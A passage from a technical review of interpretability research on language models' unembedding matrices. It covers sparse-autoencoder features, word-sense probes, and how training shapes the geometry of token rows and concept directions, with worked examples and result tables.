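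He and colleagues rebuilt 8,009 logit differences from the features in six models without a soft cap. Some were differences between a model's top token and its runner-up on web text. Others were between two specified answers to a prompt, such as "red" and "blue" after a text in which a password changes from blue to red. They counted a difference as covered if the rebuilt value had the right sign and was within 50% of the true value.

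The table compares the SAE with its two strongest competitors. The first rebuilds each contrast from 128 nearby rows using ridge regression, and the second uses the centres of k-means clusters as its dictionary.

| Model | SAE features | Nearby rows | Cluster centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 75.4% | 66.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 78.0% | 62.5% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.2% | 63.9% | 61.9% |
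| Ministral-3-8B | 77.7% | 64.8% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 71.6% | 57.9% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 75.1% | 60.0% | 62.4% |

The SAE's lead over the best alternative ranges from 8.9 to 17.3 percentage points. Its median relative error across all contrasts is 10.1%, compared with 28.9% for nearby rows. The top 256 principal components cover only 25.2%, so the high-variance directions of the matrix are a poor basis for explaining particular choices between tokens. However, PCA uses the same 256 directions for every row, while the SAE selects 256 for each row from a much larger set.

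Part of the SAE's lead over the alternatives may come from the English text, since none of the alternatives trained on hidden states. In a pilot on Qwen3.5-9B, giving the logit loss more weight late in training reduced the error on selected logits but did not improve the reconstruction of the rows. Running the same tests on an SAE trained with uniform sampling and only the row loss would show how much the rows contribute by themselves.

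Close decisions are the hardest to explain. The average error stays between 0.64 and 0.71 logits whatever the size of the true difference, and an error of 0.7 roughly doubles or halves the odds between two tokens. Coverage therefore falls from 97% for the largest differences to 23% for the smallest. In tests on the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, the features ranked the runner-up above the top token about 18% of the time.

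Another test replaces the whole unembedding matrix with its reconstruction and checks whether the model's top token stays the same. The next table shows the results for dictionaries that use 128 features per row and for dictionaries twice as large that use 256.

| Model | Row variance explained (128 → 256) | Top token unchanged (128 → 256) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 71% → 85% | 86% → 89% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 81% → 89% | 89% → 90% |
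| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 80% → 89% | 73% → 75% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 69% → 83% | 67% → 74% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 71% → 83% | 62% → 33% |

In Gemma-4-E2B, the larger dictionary reconstructs the rows better but reproduces the model's predictions much worse. A likely reason is that the row loss weights errors equally in all directions, while their effect on a logit depends on h. If h = (5, 0.5), an error of 0.1 in a row's first coordinate changes the logit by 0.5, but the same error in the second coordinate changes it by 0.05. The soft cap can't be responsible, because it preserves the ranking of tokens.

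The earlier problem of arbitrary coordinates applies here too. An invertible change of coordinates can change the length of the residual r_v but not h · r_v, so the average of (h · r_v)² over many contexts would be a better measure of error than the squared length of r_v. Computing that average requires hidden states, so the rows alone don't determine which reconstruction errors matter. The logit loss addresses this only for the top token at each position.

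Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that features capture shared meaning either. The larger dictionary for Ministral-3-8B has 131,072 features for 131,072 rows, so it could in principle store every row as its own feature. It would then score perfectly on all these tests without identifying anything the rows have in common.

### Are the features interpretable and stable?

Some features correspond to attributes that several tokens share. He et al. examined the rows for 19 cities in Ministral-3-8B. A feature for major cities ranked in the top three in 16 of them, and a feature for the correct country ranked in the top four in 17. No feature for another country ranked in the top four. The pattern was weaker for weekdays and months. In 12 of their 19 rows, a feature for the name's position in the week or year, such as "three" for Wednesday, ranked above features for other numbers. The matching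 number feature was the strongest in the row for "July" but ranked 68th in the row for "May", and the rows for October to December had no matching feature.

A language model drafted the feature labels from each feature's top tokens, and one of the researchers then checked 99 labels from the published figures.

| Result of the check | Labels |
|---|---|
| Top tokens formed a readable group | 85 |
| Top tokens shared only a form, such as single capital letters | 14 |
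| Group was relevant to the example, and its contribution had the expected sign | 66 |

About a third of the labels did not support the interpretation of the figure in which they appeared. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working from the top tokens alone, agreed with the researcher's classification in 81.8% of cases. Both checks covered features that were shown in the figures mostly because they made large contributions, so neither measures how many of the dictionary's tens of thousands of features are readable.

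The figures also leave out most of each score. Accounting for 80% of the total size of the contributions takes a median of 76 features in Qwen3.5-2B, and between 65 and 107 across the six models. The weaker features also matter for the predictions. When He and colleagues kept only 64 of the 256 features per row in Gemma-4-E4B, the rebuilt matrix preserved the top token in 0.8% of cases instead of 74%. Dictionaries trained with 64 features per row from the start did far better, preserving the top token in 78–82% of cases on Qwen3.5-2B, although about half of their features never became active.

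Another concern is whether a second training run would find the same features. He and colleagues trained three SAEs on Qwen3.5-2B with different random seeds, at each of two sizes. For a contrast such as "bug" and "insect", they collected the top tokens of the features that most favoured each word. The third SAE recovered 72–75% of the tokens on which the other two agreed, compared with 43–49% for a nearest-neighbour method and under 2% for unrelated contrasts. The comparison with nearest neighbours is somewhat biased towards the SAEs, because the tokens to look for came from two other SAEs.

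The complete token groups were much less consistent. Two runs' groups for the same word shared only 21–24% of their combined tokens, so two groups of equal size would have about 35–39% of their tokens in common. The directions also varied. The average cosine between matched features was 0.31–0.34 in the larger dictionaries and 0.52–0.55 in the smaller ones. Tokens that one run puts in a single feature may be spread over several in another. Up to three features from a second run recovered a median of 83–90% of a feature's top tokens, compared with 25% for randomly chosen tokens of similar frequency.

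A broad grouping of tokens therefore seems to be a property of the matrix, while how an SAE divides it into features depends partly on the training run. It would be safer to say that tokens related to software defects favoured "bug" than that feature 21,804 did. A single dictionary can also split a group across several features. On a prompt where Qwen3.5-2B preferred "delete" to "summarize", three features with nearly the same top tokens, all forms of "delete", contributed 2.9, 1.7 and 1.6 logits.

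### Do the features separate word senses?

He and colleagues tested whether feature contributions reveal which sense of an ambiguous word fits a text. They used CoarseWSD-20, a set of sentences each labelled with the intended sense of one of 20 ambiguous words. They put each sentence into a template that ended where the ambiguous word could come next, and split that word's logit into feature contributions. For every sense, they used training sentences to choose the eight features whose contributions differed most between that sense and the others. They assigned each new sentence the sense whose eight features contributed most in total.

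The scores are balanced accuracies, which give each sense of a word equal weight.

| | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words tested | 20 | 20 | 13 |
| Eight features per sense | 89.9% | 92.3% | 79.8% |
| Eight features, shuffled training labels | 40.8% | 40.7% | 42.2% |
| All feature contributions | 94.7% | 97.0% | 89.2% |
| The whole hidden state | 95.8% | 97.1% | 92.0% |

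It would be easy to read this as showing that the row for "bug" stores its senses separately and that the SAE has pulled them apart. But the row is the same in every sentence, and so are its coefficients. Suppose the row contains one unit of an insect feature with direction (1, 0) and two units of a software feature with direction (0, 1), ignoring the offset and residual:

| Text | h | Insect contribution | Software contribution |
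|---|---|---|---|
| About beetles | (4, 1) | 1 × 4 = 4 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| About programs | (1, 4) | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

All the variation between the two texts comes from h. This fits the last line of the results, where a simple classifier that compares whole hidden states without using the dictionary does slightly better than all the features together. The row selects up to 256 directions along which to examine the state and provides readable tokens for each.

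Even that contribution needs a stronger control. Shuffling the labels shows that the eight features carry information about senses, but not that directions from the row are especially good for extracting it. Projections onto 256 random directions would also preserve much of the information in h, and choosing the best eight for each sense might also give high accuracy. Features from an unrelated word's row would be another useful comparison. If either set of features did nearly as well, the result would mostly reflect information in the hidden states rather than anything specific to the word's row.

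The models often weren't close to producing the word in question, either. Its median rank among possible next tokens was 10 in Qwen3.5-9B, 174 in Qwen3.5-2B and 1,131 in the Llama model. So the method often uses the word's row to examine a state that makes other words more likely. This is a legitimate way to probe the state, but it doesn't explain why the model would produce the word.

### Concepts that need several tokens

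A row feature can group several tokens under one concept, and the SAE can also separate the concepts within a single token. For example, Qwen3.5-2B has a single Chinese token meaning "simple structure", and separate groups of features correspond to its two parts. Words that the tokenizer splits into pieces pose a different difficulty, because no single row represents the whole word.

The model produces such a word one token at a time, with a new hidden state for each. For a word made of tokens a and b, the log-probability is

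log P(word) = (h₁ · w_a − log Z₁) + (h₂ · w_b − log Z₂)

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the softmax totals at the two steps. The order matters, since "overturn" and "turnover" could consist of the same two tokens. Averaging the two rows would discard that order.

*Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) represents a word as a frame, an ordered list of linearly independent rows, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. It then combines words that share a meaning in Open Multilingual Wordnet, a version of WordNet that covers many languages, into a frame for the concept. This extends the linear approach of Park and colleagues to words such as "princess", which they had to leave out.

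Two tests support the proposal, but neither is very demanding. In the first, over 99% of words in the WordNet data had linearly independent rows for their tokens. Almost any small set of vectors in thousands of dimensions would pass, including randomly chosen rows. The clearest way for a word to fail is to contain the same token twice, which is more likely in longer words. This might help explain why Microsoft's Phi 3 models scored lower on words of more than five tokens.

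In the second test, words had positive projections onto the frames of their own concepts, while random frames had projections near zero. But each word helps define its concept's frame. If a concept's frame were the average of n unrelated word frames of equal length, each word's projection onto it would still be positive, equal to 1/n of the word frame's squared length. The nonsense categories from the previous section would be a better baseline, because the words in an arbitrary list also help define that list's frame.

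*Frame Representation Hypothesis* also uses concept frames to guide text generation, by choosing among tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. This could help control what a model writes. But the choice comes after the model has computed its scores, so success wouldn't show that any layer represents the concept in the same way.

The "bug" problem also affects word fragments, and more severely. The row for "pr" is shared by every word that the tokenizer starts with "pr", including "princess" if it splits the word there, so the row can contain very little information about royalty. When the model predicts "pr", whatever leads it toward "princess" rather than another word with the same beginning has to be in the hidden state.

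## Where does the arrangement come from, and when in training does it form?

The rows of the unembedding matrix start as random numbers, so any categories, contrasts or features in them come from training. The gradient rule that explained the rows of unused tokens also explains a good deal about which rows end up close together.

### How a training step moves the rows

At each position in the training text, the model gives every token a probability, and the loss is −log p_t, where t is the token that actually came next. Writing out softmax gives

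loss = −h · w_t + log Σ exp(h · w_u)

where the sum runs over all tokens u. The first term contributes −h to the derivative for row t and nothing for the other rows. The second contributes p_v h to the derivative for every row v. Gradient descent moves each row against its derivative, so with a learning rate η

change in w_v = η (y_v − p_v) h

with y_v equal to 1 for the next token and 0 for the rest, as before. In the running example, h is (2, 0.5). If the next token is "queen" and η is 0.1, the step has these effects:

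| Token | y_v − p_v | Change in row | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | −0.73 | (−0.145, −0.036) | 2.5 | 2.19 |
| queen | 0.73 | (0.147, 0.037) | 1.5 | 1.81 |
| apple | −0.01 | (−0.002, 0.000) | −2 | −2.00 |

The row for "queen" moves towards h. The row for "king" moves away from h by nearly as much, because the model had given "king" most of the probability, and the row for "apple" hardly moves.

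Averaging over the whole training text gives

average change in w_v = η (f_v m_v − average of p_v h)

Here f_v is the share of positions at which v comes next, and m_v is the mean hidden state there. *Probability Signature* (Yao and Xu, 2025) gives this formula for training in very small steps. At the start of training, the model gives all tokens roughly equal probability, so the last term is about the same for every row, and the differences between rows come from f_v m_v. Two tokens that follow similar contexts have similar means, so training pulls their rows in similar directions and pulls the more common token's row further.

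The same pressure continues later in training. Suppose "cup" and "glass" are equally likely in every context, and let δ be the row for "cup" minus the row for "glass". If h · δ is positive in some context, the model gives "cup" too high a probability relative to "glass" there, and the average training step lowers h · δ. If h · δ is negative, the average step raises it. The contrast shrinks until h · δ is zero in every context, so the two rows can differ only in directions orthogonal to every hidden state. If "cup" is instead always three times as likely as "glass", h · δ settles at log 3 in every context, which reflects only the difference in frequency.

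The rows should therefore reflect which tokens can replace one another more than which tokens appear near one another. "Truck" can often replace "car" in a text, while "road" rarely can, even though "car" and "road" often occur together. *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) compared distances between word vectors in Pythia-12B with human ratings of similarity, as between "car" and "truck", and relatedness, as between "car" and "road". The correlation was 0.56 for similarity and 0.21 for relatedness. GloVe vectors, which come from counts of words near each other, gave 0.59 and 0.50. The Pythia figures are for the input embeddings, so they support the prediction about unembedding rows only indirectly.

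### Rows follow the tokens that come before

The formula treats the hidden states h as fixed, but they change during training too, so a theory of the rows also needs a model of h. Yao and Xu use a simple linear model in which h is the sum of the input embeddings of the tokens in the text. The mean m_v then depends only on which tokens tend to precede v.

In a language model, the early movement of each token's unembedding row is approximately the distribution of the token immediately before it, passed through the input embeddings. A token's input embedding moves according to the distribution of the token immediately after it. The row for "Francisco" would thus depend heavily on "San", while the input embedding of "San" would depend on "Francisco". In an untied model, the unembedding matrix therefore learns from preceding tokens and the input embedding matrix from following ones.

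Yao and Xu tested this on small arithmetic tasks. In one, the model adds a key from 101 to 140 and two numbers from 11 to 20, wrapping from 140 back to 101. The two smaller numbers add up to between 22 and 40, so each answer can appear after 19 of the 40 keys. For the next answer, that set of keys shifts by one. Neighbouring answers, including 140 and 101, therefore have similar distributions of preceding tokens. As predicted, the unembedding rows for the answers formed a ring.

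The linear model formed this ring even though it couldn't learn the task, which requires a non-linear network. The statistics of the answers are enough to produce a ring of numbers in the rows, so finding one isn't evidence that a model can do modular arithmetic, let alone that it uses the ring to do so.

They also trained models with the Qwen2.5 architecture on different parts of the Pile, a large public text collection. Cosines between tokens' unembedding rows correlated with cosines between the distributions of tokens that come just before them. Cosines between input embeddings correlated with cosines between the distributions of tokens that come just after, most closely for pairs of very similar tokens. The analysis leaves out attention, so it can explain why unembedding rows reflect the previous token but not how they come to reflect words further back.

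### Factoring a table of contexts and next tokens

In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) make the opposite simplification. They ignore the network that computes the hidden states and treat each distinct context's hidden state as a vector that training can place anywhere. They also assume that these vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens.

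Their theory starts from a table with one row per token and one column per context. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows that context in the training text and 0 if it never does. The theory can ignore the exact probabilities because finite logits can produce a probability of 5%, for example, but not a probability of zero. Training therefore keeps pushing down the logits of tokens that never follow a context, relative to the others, and in the long run this growing part of the logits dominates. It depends only on where the zeros are in the table.

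As training continues and the penalty on large weights goes to zero, the rows and hidden states approach directions given by the SVD of this growing part. Subtracting each column's mean from the table approximates this part well, although the proof covers only symmetric cases. If factor k has singular value σ_k, a token's coordinate on that factor is √σ_k times its entry in the factor's token pattern, and a context's coordinate is √σ_k times its entry in the context pattern.

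The following table is a small example with contexts of the form "The organism that … is the".

| | moves | grows from seed | has fur | has feathers | bears acorns | has thorns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| owl | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| oak | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| rose | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After centring, it has three factors:

| Factor | Singular value | dog | owl | oak | rose |
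|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dog against owl | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Multiplying by the square roots of the singular values gives a row of (0.66, 0.71, 0) for "dog", (0.66, −0.71, 0) for "owl" and (−0.66, 0, 0.71) for "oak". The cosine is −0.07 between "dog" and "owl" and −0.46 between "dog" and "oak". The rows for "dog" and "owl" are closer, without any label marking them as animals, because the two words share the context "moves".

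If we delete the first two columns, each remaining context has only one possible next token, and all four rows become equally far apart. This seriously limits the theory, because most long contexts in real text occur only once. With a separate free vector for each of them, the theory would relate "dog" and "owl" only through their frequencies. In a real model, similar contexts produce similar hidden states because one network computes them all, and the theory leaves that network out. Zhao and Thrampoulidis say that fitting transformers into their framework remains an open problem.

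The theory suggests why training settles on one version of the matrix, even though any invertible A would give the same predictions. It assumes equal penalties on the size of the rows and the hidden states, which lead training to split each singular value equally between them. A real transformer normalises its hidden states and has no such penalty on them, so its rows needn't follow this split.

The theory also predicts the order of learning. With a squared-error loss and small starting weights, factor k appears at a time proportional to 1/σ_k, so the model would separate animals from plants in 58% of the time it takes to separate dogs from owls. Nava and Wyart derived the same broad-to-fine order from word counts. There is no proof of this prediction for the loss that language models use, but a two-layer transformer trained on a similar toy dataset behaved as predicted. It separated animals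 from plants by epoch 20 and learned finer properties, such as reproducing with pollen, between epochs 40 and 200.

For a test on real text, Zhao and Thrampoulidis built the table for 1,000 tokens and 10,000 frequent contexts of two to six tokens. Single factors were mostly uninterpretable. Tokens with the same signs on the top five to seven factors formed clearer groups, such as past-tense verbs, proper names and months, though most of the groups were grammatical. Factoring the table for GPT-2 would have taken too much computation, so they took the SVD of the model's own matrix and again found readable groups. These groups show that the matrix has structure, but not that the structure comes from the table. GPT-2 also has about 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions, which is far from what the theory assumes.

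### Why row contrasts become parallel

Neither account explains why "queen" minus "king" should be parallel to "woman" minus "man". *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a model in which each token has a yes or no value for every concept. A context fixes some of these values and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not sex.

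They identify two causes of parallel contrasts. The first applies to contexts that leave sex open. If the odds of female over male are the same in all these contexts, whatever the other concepts are, then h · (w_queen − w_king) and h · (w_woman − w_man) equal the same constant for every hidden state h from these contexts, so the two contrasts must be identical within the space that those hidden states span. This is the earlier link between parallel contrasts and regular odds, and here the regularity comes from independence between concepts.

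The second cause is gradient descent, which applies to contexts that rule out one word of a pair. After a text about a man, "queen" should have a probability of zero, so training keeps lengthening the contrast between "king" and "queen". Jiang and colleagues analyse a simplified version with two fixed hidden states, one for each sex. Every training step adds a positive combination of the same two vectors to each contrast, whichever pair of words it belongs to. As the contrasts grow, their starting points matter less, and their directions converge.

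If the hidden states are also trained, and all the vectors start at right angles to each other with equal length, the difference between the two hidden states converges to the same direction as the contrasts. A concept's row-side direction r and its hidden-state direction s would then coincide without whitening. This may partly explain why the ordinary dot product did so well in Park and colleagues' test on LLaMA-2.

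However, the convergence may be slow. Under the exponential loss in their proof, the push weakens as the contrast grows, so the length grows only logarithmically with training steps. In a real training run, many other pressures also act on the same rows.

Jiang and colleagues simulated three to seven concepts, with as many dimensions as concepts. Average cosines ranged from 0.97 to 1.00 between row contrasts for the same concept, and from 0.97 to 0.99 between row contrasts and hidden-state differences. In LLaMA-2-7B, the researchers compared hidden-state differences between translated sentences with row contrasts for 27 concepts. The French–Spanish difference aligned better with contrasts between languages than with most others, but the cosines were far below those in the simulations.

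One reason may be that the model of concepts is too neat. If every combination of values were a token, 15 concepts would use up LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000. Words such as "bug" also don't have a single set of values. In the simulations, though, contrasts were still parallel when some combinations or contexts were missing.

### Why the months form a circle

Yes-or-no values don't suit continuous or cyclic concepts. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues explain the geometry of such concepts in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), using the same normalised co-occurrence matrix M that Nava and Wyart used for hierarchies. Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months occur near each other, relative to their frequencies, depends mainly on the interval between them, so January and March co-occur about as much as June and August. This is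 a translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount leaves the value roughly unchanged.

Four seasons are enough to see how a circle follows. Let M be 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. Its eigenvectors are waves around the year:

| Eigenvector (spring, summer, autumn, winter) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.2 |
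| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.8 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 |

Centring removes the first eigenvector. Word2vec approximately learns the main eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, so the next two place spring at (0.63, 0), summer at (0, 0.63), autumn at (−0.63, 0) and winter at (0, −0.63), all on a circle. With twelve months there are more waves, but the faster ones have smaller eigenvalues, so they only add ripples to the circle. For sequences that don't wrap round, such as years, similar mathematics gives an open curve.

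The circle doesn't depend on the months appearing together. Karkada and colleagues took co-occurrence counts for 25,000 words from English Wikipedia and replaced the value for every pair of months with the one expected by chance. Vectors with 1,000 dimensions built from the altered counts still put the months in a circle, in the right order. Other seasonal words carry the same information. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August". Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the order, but adding the number words "one" to "seventeen" was not.

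This robustness gives some reason to expect the months' unembedding rows to form a circle too. Training on a text about skiing pulls the row for "December" towards the text's hidden state more often than the row for "August", whether or not the text mentions another month. But Karkada and colleagues tested word vectors and the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, not its unembedding rows. A simple test would be to project the twelve centred rows onto their top two principal components.

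The row for "May" would probably be out of place, because it is also used to predict the verb. For this reason, Karkada and colleagues left "May" out when they computed the main directions of the word vectors. In Gemma's residual stream, "May" lay on the circle, since the prompt made clear that it was a month. The same ambiguity may explain why the feature for the number five was so weak in Ministral's row for "May".

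The four theories concern different vectors, and their tests don't always match their proofs:

| Source | Vectors in the theory | Vectors tested in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and Xu | unembedding rows and input embeddings | both, in models with the Qwen2.5 architecture |
| Zhao and Thrampoulidis | unembedding rows and free hidden states | GPT-2's tied matrix and final hidden states |
| Jiang and colleagues | unembedding rows and hidden states | both, in LLaMA-2-7B |
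| Karkada and colleagues | word2vec-style word vectors | hidden states of Gemma 2 2B |

### When the structure appears

All four accounts link the arrangement to simple statistics of the text, which a model could pick up early. Papadimitriou and Prince checked this with 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B. At each checkpoint, they correlated the distances between word vectors with outside measures, such as human similarity ratings and parts of speech.

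In Pythia, the correlation with meaning came close to its final value within 10,000 steps, or about 7% of training. The correlations with part of speech and verb class peaked around 15% of the way through training and then fell slightly. The main figures are for the input embeddings, but the output matrix behaved similarly. The correlation between distances in the two matrices was fairly low, but it also peaked at around 15% before declining.

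The vectors kept moving after that. In Pythia's input embeddings, the pairs that drew closest together late in training were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals, such as "qubit" and "qubits". This fits the idea that broad distinctions come first, but it could also be because rare words get less training. Papadimitriou and Prince say that their method can't fully separate frequency from other causes. Outside the 100 most common words, the distances between input vectors stayed partly correlated with their random starting values.

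In *Learning to Read Out*, He and colleagues looked at the unembedding matrix itself and at an earlier stage of training. Training a separate SAE on each checkpoint would make it hard to follow a feature over time, because different runs divide the same tokens differently. They instead fitted one sparse dictionary to 32 checkpoints at once:

row v at checkpoint t ≈ bias at t + Σ z_{v,i} d_i at t

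Each token has one coefficient z_{v,i} per feature, shared by all checkpoints, while each feature has a separate direction d_i at every checkpoint. A feature contributes to a token's row only at checkpoints where its contribution would exceed a learned threshold, so the same feature can appear or fade during training. The dictionaries explained 81–92% of the variance in the unembedding rows of Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B and OLMo-2-7B.

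To find when the matrix changed most, one study combined six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints, such as how far feature directions rotated. The combined score is high only when several measures rise together. For a baseline, the study shifted each measure along the training timeline by a different amount, which preserves its shape but removes any alignment in time with the others.

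| Model | Window of greatest change | Share of training | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | steps 512–1,600 | 0.4–1.1% | 0.005 |
| Pythia-1B | steps 512–1,600 | 0.4–1.1% | 0.005 |
| Pythia-6.9B | steps 512–1,600 | 0.4–1.1% | 0.04 |
| OLMo-2-7B | steps 9,000–28,000 | 1–3% of the first stage | 0.12 |

The evidence for the early window is fairly strong in Pythia, where 20 of 21 dictionaries gave that window and the other gave the one next to it. Measures that don't use a dictionary put the largest movement slightly earlier, at step 256 or 512. In OLMo-2-7B, chance alignment could easily produce a result as strong as the one found. Its matrix also grew more gradually, so language models may not generally go through a single early reorganisation.

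How individual features develop is less certain. In the main Pythia-1B dictionary, 24% of features peaked early and decayed, compared with 0.02% in a dictionary fitted only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards.

He et al. also tested the rows without the dictionary, by training linear probes to recognise 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, from the centred rows of Pythia-160M. Median accuracy on held-out tokens rose from 0.499, which is chance, at the start of training to 0.874 at the end. All 35 categories became decodable by step 1,000, and accuracy on 33 of them rose most between steps 128 and 1,000.

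The threshold for "decodable" was low. Accuracy had to be at least 0.55 or 0.05 above its starting value, whichever was higher, for three checkpoints in a row. But the controls are good, and by step 1,000 every category was decoded more accurately than shuffled labels and random sets of tokens with similar frequency, length and spacing. When all forms of a word were kept on the same side of the split, 34 of the 35 categories were still decodable by that step, and the final median fell only to 0.841.

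These dates are compatible with the later ones from Papadimitriou and Prince, because a probe needs only one direction that separates a category, while the distance measure depends on the arrangement of many words.

### Information that the matrix doesn't yet express

If the unembedding matrix is still changing, a model's outputs may not reflect all the information in its hidden states. He et al. call information "available" when a linear probe can read it from the hidden state h, and "natively expressed" when the model's own unembedding matrix gives the correct token a higher logit than a specified wrong one.

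Their main example is choosing between "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Suppose the hidden state h is (1, 3) after a plural subject and (1, −3) after a singular one, and the row for "are" minus the row for "is" is (1, 0). The difference in logits is 1 in both cases, so the model always gives "are" the higher logit and is right half the time. A probe on the second coordinate would identify the subject's number every time. If the row difference changes to (1, 1), the logit differences become 4 and −2, and the model gets both cases right. Changing the hidden states to (3, 1) and (−3, 1) instead would also work.

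In Pythia-6.9B, the probe was nearly perfect on simple sentences of this kind by step 512, while the model's predictions were at chance. Probes given only the prompt's tokens or random vectors also stayed near chance, so the hidden states did encode the subject's number, although the unembedding matrix at that stage would not have shown it.

To test whether the matrix lagged behind the hidden states, He and colleagues kept the hidden states fixed and swapped in matrices from other checkpoints. With the step-512 hidden states of Pythia-6.9B, even the best matrix from the other intermediate checkpoints scored at chance. A matrix from later in training therefore wouldn't have been enough on its own, and the hidden states probably had to change too.

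For next-token prediction in general, the matrix did lag behind the hidden states. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, using Pythia-1B's step-1,000 matrix lowered the loss by 1.50 nats with the step-256 hidden states and by 0.15 nats with the step-512 states. After a correction for rotation, a matrix from a later intermediate checkpoint still did better than the model's own in every language.

That correction matters because two checkpoints may use different rotations of the residual stream. On the step-1,000 states of Pythia-1B, the final matrix raised accuracy on "is" and "are" from 0.800 to 0.925, and most of that gain came from eight dictionary features. But when He and colleagues rotated the final matrix to match the step-1,000 matrix as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 0.566.

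A rotation preserves how the rows are arranged relative to one another, so if the gain came from a better arrangement, it should have survived the rotation. The gain apparently depended on where the final rows pointed in the original coordinates. The rotation may also have been a poor correction for this task, since it is fitted to the whole vocabulary and can turn the contrast between two particular words the wrong way. Either way, the 0.925 isn't strong evidence that the step-1,000 matrix failed to express what the states contained. The probe result doesn't have this problem, because it uses no matrix from another checkpoint.

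### Changing how fast the matrix learns

Swaps compare finished checkpoints, so they can't show whether a faster-learning matrix would have changed the course of training. He and colleagues trained four models with 31 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order, from the same starting weights. Three differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding matrix. The fourth used the normal rate but reached it in half the usual warm-up steps.

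| Learning rate of the matrix | Median step at which features peaked | Gap between probe and outputs closed by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 × normal | 128 | step 2,048 |
| Normal | 64 | step 1,024 |
| 4 × normal | 32 | step 1,024 |

The probe in this experiment predicted whether the next token was common or rare, not its grammatical number. Its early advantage over the model's outputs was largest in the slow run. In that run, the step-512 matrix predicted the next token from the step-256 hidden states better than the step-256 matrix did, by 0.91 nats, and it still did better after correction for rotation. In the fast run, each checkpoint's own matrix worked best on its hidden states. Shortening the warm-up didn't change when features peaked, so the end of warm-up may fall inside Pythia's window by coincidence.

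After 0.27 billion tokens, the fast run's loss was 1.20 nats below the normal run's and 2.08 below the slow run's, but by the end all the runs were within 0.06 nats of one another. The large early difference in ability was therefore mostly a difference in timing. It is hard to say how much of this came directly from the matrix, because changing its learning rate also changes the gradients that reach the hidden states. The effect may also be smaller in larger models, because the matrix makes up about 42% of the parameters in these models but only about 10% in Pythia-1B. He and colleagues ran each setting only once.

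## Do concepts lie in the same directions in the matrix and in the residual stream?

The causal account gives each concept two vectors: a row-side direction r, which detects the concept in a hidden state, and a hidden-state direction s, which changes it. Both have d entries, so we can ask whether they lie in the same part of the space in trained models. Acharya and colleagues examined this after whitening failed to help them transfer concepts between languages. They compared both kinds of direction with the eigenvectors of Σ and found that their hidden-state directions leaned towards low variance, while their row contrasts leaned towards high variance. They suggest that models rotate meaning out of high-variance ("loud") directions and into low-variance ("quiet") ones as they process text.

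There is decent evidence for this kind of difference in some models. The rotation is more doubtful, because random directions also tend towards low variance and the causal account predicts a difference between r and s anyway.

### Measuring where a direction lies

Acharya and colleagues took the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues had used and built hidden-state directions in three ways.

- Mean differences: they subtracted the final-layer state for "king" from the one for "queen", did the same for the concept's other pairs, and averaged the results.
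- SAE features: they found the features of a published SAE that responded most differently to the two sides of the pairs, and used the directions those features add to the hidden state.
- Linear probes: they trained a classifier to tell the two sides apart and used its weight vector.

For the row-side version, they averaged the row contrasts of the same pairs.

The energy of a direction v along a unit eigenvector u is the share of v's squared length that lies along u, (v · u)² / |v|². A curve summarises all d shares by plotting their running total, from the highest-variance eigenvector to the lowest, against the cumulative share of variance. If the energy is distributed in the same way as the variance, the curve is a diagonal line. The Gini deviation is the signed area between the curve and the diagonal, and it is negative if the energy lies mostly in low-variance directions.

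Suppose Σ = diag(4, 0.25), so the first axis accounts for 94% of the variance. With two axes, the deviation is half the difference between the first axis's share of the energy and its share of the variance.

| Direction | Energy on the first axis | Gini deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in proportion to variance | 94% | 0 |
| (1, 0.5) | 80% | −0.07 |
| Random direction, on average | 50% | −0.22 |
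| (0, 1) | 0% | −0.47 |

In the models tested, random directions scored between −0.16 and −0.28, because a random direction spreads its energy evenly over axes with very uneven variance. A negative score alone therefore does not show that concepts avoid the high-variance directions.

### Hidden-state directions

The mean differences scored below zero in all 17 base models, with an average of −0.282. The average barely depended on how Acharya and colleagues computed Σ. Subtracting the mean row, using the whole vocabulary or using the input embeddings each gave an average between −0.27 and −0.29, and weighting tokens by frequency gave about −0.35. The 15 categories of word pairs they added, such as animals and their young, scored the same as the original semantic concepts.

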